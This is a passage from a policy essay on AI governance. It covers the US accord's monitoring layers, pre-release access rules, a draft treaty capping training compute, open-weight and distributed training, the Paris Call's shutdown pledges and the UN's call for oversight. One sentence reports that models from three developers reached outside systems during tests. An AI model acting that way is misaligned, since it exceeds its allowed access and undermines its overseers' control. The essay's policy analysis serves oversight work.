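The White House accord of September 2026 also applies to companies, not sites. Mascellino describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Stan reports that each company aims to have such a committee meet by 31 January 2027.

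These controls can work however a company arranges its chips, because the evidence comes from inside the company. Relying on that evidence is also a weakness, because the accord gives no regulator the power to demand it. The accord creates no new legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, which own three of the five largest sites, are not among the six signatories, so the accord does not commit them to report what their tenants do.

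The US government also wants to see models before the public does. Under an order that Trump signed in June, it asks for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order*, 2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the delay to industry objections.

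The access is voluntary, but the government has stronger tools. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare reported in October. The department could act quickly because one known company controlled those models.

Even compulsory access before release would leave gaps. A foreign developer can publish weights without asking the US government. Models can also cause harm before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026 that models had reached outside systems during tests. Rules about training and testing would have to cover the period before release.

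### A treaty that would gather the chips together

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would force chips into places where inspectors can watch them, rather than relying on training being indivisible. Within 120 days, members would have to put every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site. Private companies could keep their data centres, but if the chips were in too many places to monitor, the treaty's technical body could require members to move them into fewer.

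The limit of 16 comes from the limits on training. The researchers calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

Anyone planning a run between those two sizes would have to submit the code and training data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

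The draft would end frontier training as companies now do it. DeepSeek-V3's training run was three times the limit, and Grok 4's was 500 times the limit. Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5 would be illegal, and even the $106,000 adaptation of a model to Indian languages would probably need approval. Covenant-72B's run was small enough to be legal with approval, but each participant's eight B200 chips would count as a cluster that somebody would have to declare.

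The researchers defend these limits by arguing that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, a risk no government would accept from a nuclear power station. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. A reader who thinks the danger is much smaller, or expects to recognise it in time, will find the limits far too strict.

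Controlling chips would not be enough. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, a task that takes 16 H100s today will take less than one in three years:

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6

Regulators would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues consider that unacceptable, so they would also ban research that makes general-purpose training more efficient or the treaty harder to verify, including work on training across scattered machines. The ban would probably cover much of what Magic and Google DeepMind have published.

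Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with measures that build trust between countries.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were open-weight. The draft treaty would restrict further training of these models but not their use, which limits what control over training can achieve.

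### When many owners can train or copy a model

If independent owners could train a frontier model together over the internet, a government might find no single company to regulate and no single site to shut down. Kryś and colleagues worry about this, but it is still some way off. They estimated in 2025 that start-ups working on this kind of training had raised about $145 million in total. Stargate Abilene cost more than 200 times as much. One start-up hoped to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year, but no known internet run has yet come close to the size of a frontier run.

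Open-weight models already create much the same problem. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot control how others change or use the model, even if it trained the model on one heavily guarded campus. Governments therefore need rules about use and defences against misuse in all three cases. If training needed one place and one owner, governments could at least decide which weights became public.

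Many bodies would have to act here, because no single body could control the training. Public testing institutes can examine open weights without permission. Websites that host models can refuse to distribute the most dangerous ones, and national regulators can hold businesses responsible for how they use models. These bodies can see published weights, products and reports of harm, but they can do little about a person who already has a copy and uses it in private.

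Defenders have some time because open-weight models are still some months behind closed ones. If a government learns what a closed model can do, software companies can start fixing the flaws that model finds before an open-weight model finds them too. The June order, which PPC Land reports includes a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, is a step toward this.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can always keep up, and give biological weapons as a possible example of a technology that favours the attacker. This objection is serious because a few months' warning is much less useful against a new disease than against a software flaw, for which a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day.

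Suppressing training over the internet would also have drawbacks. Kryś and colleagues think that models with many owners could limit the power of a few large companies. They also describe methods that let people train a shared model on private data without handing the data over. Several countries could use these methods to train a model together while each kept its data at home.

### Paris and the United Nations

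In September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign, but published its own appeal, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Its text, given in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks".

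Most of the Paris Call fits the case of one owner with many sites. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral promised mechanisms for shutting models down. A company can keep that promise for a model on its own servers, wherever they are, but not for weights that others have downloaded. This matters particularly for Mistral, which has published many of its models. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also calls for AI to be "widely available to all", which is hard to combine with strict control over who holds the weights.

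The signatories also promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which would be useful even if training had many owners. An alert about a new kind of attack helps defenders whether the attacker used a company's service or a downloaded copy. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that sharing alerts was one of three priorities President Macron set out at talks in Paris, along with independent public assessments of models and accountability for developers. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines, neither the United States nor China signed it, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power.

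On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The request leaves open what the overseers would examine. If they tracked companies and chips, they would need the cooperation of the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are. A smaller group of countries could begin with rules on use and shared incident reports, but would have little influence over training in other countries.

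A year is also very little time, judging by how long governments took to found CERN and agree on the IAEA's inspections. They could agree more quickly on a common form for reporting large training runs and serious incidents, since the EU already requires developers to provide much of this information.
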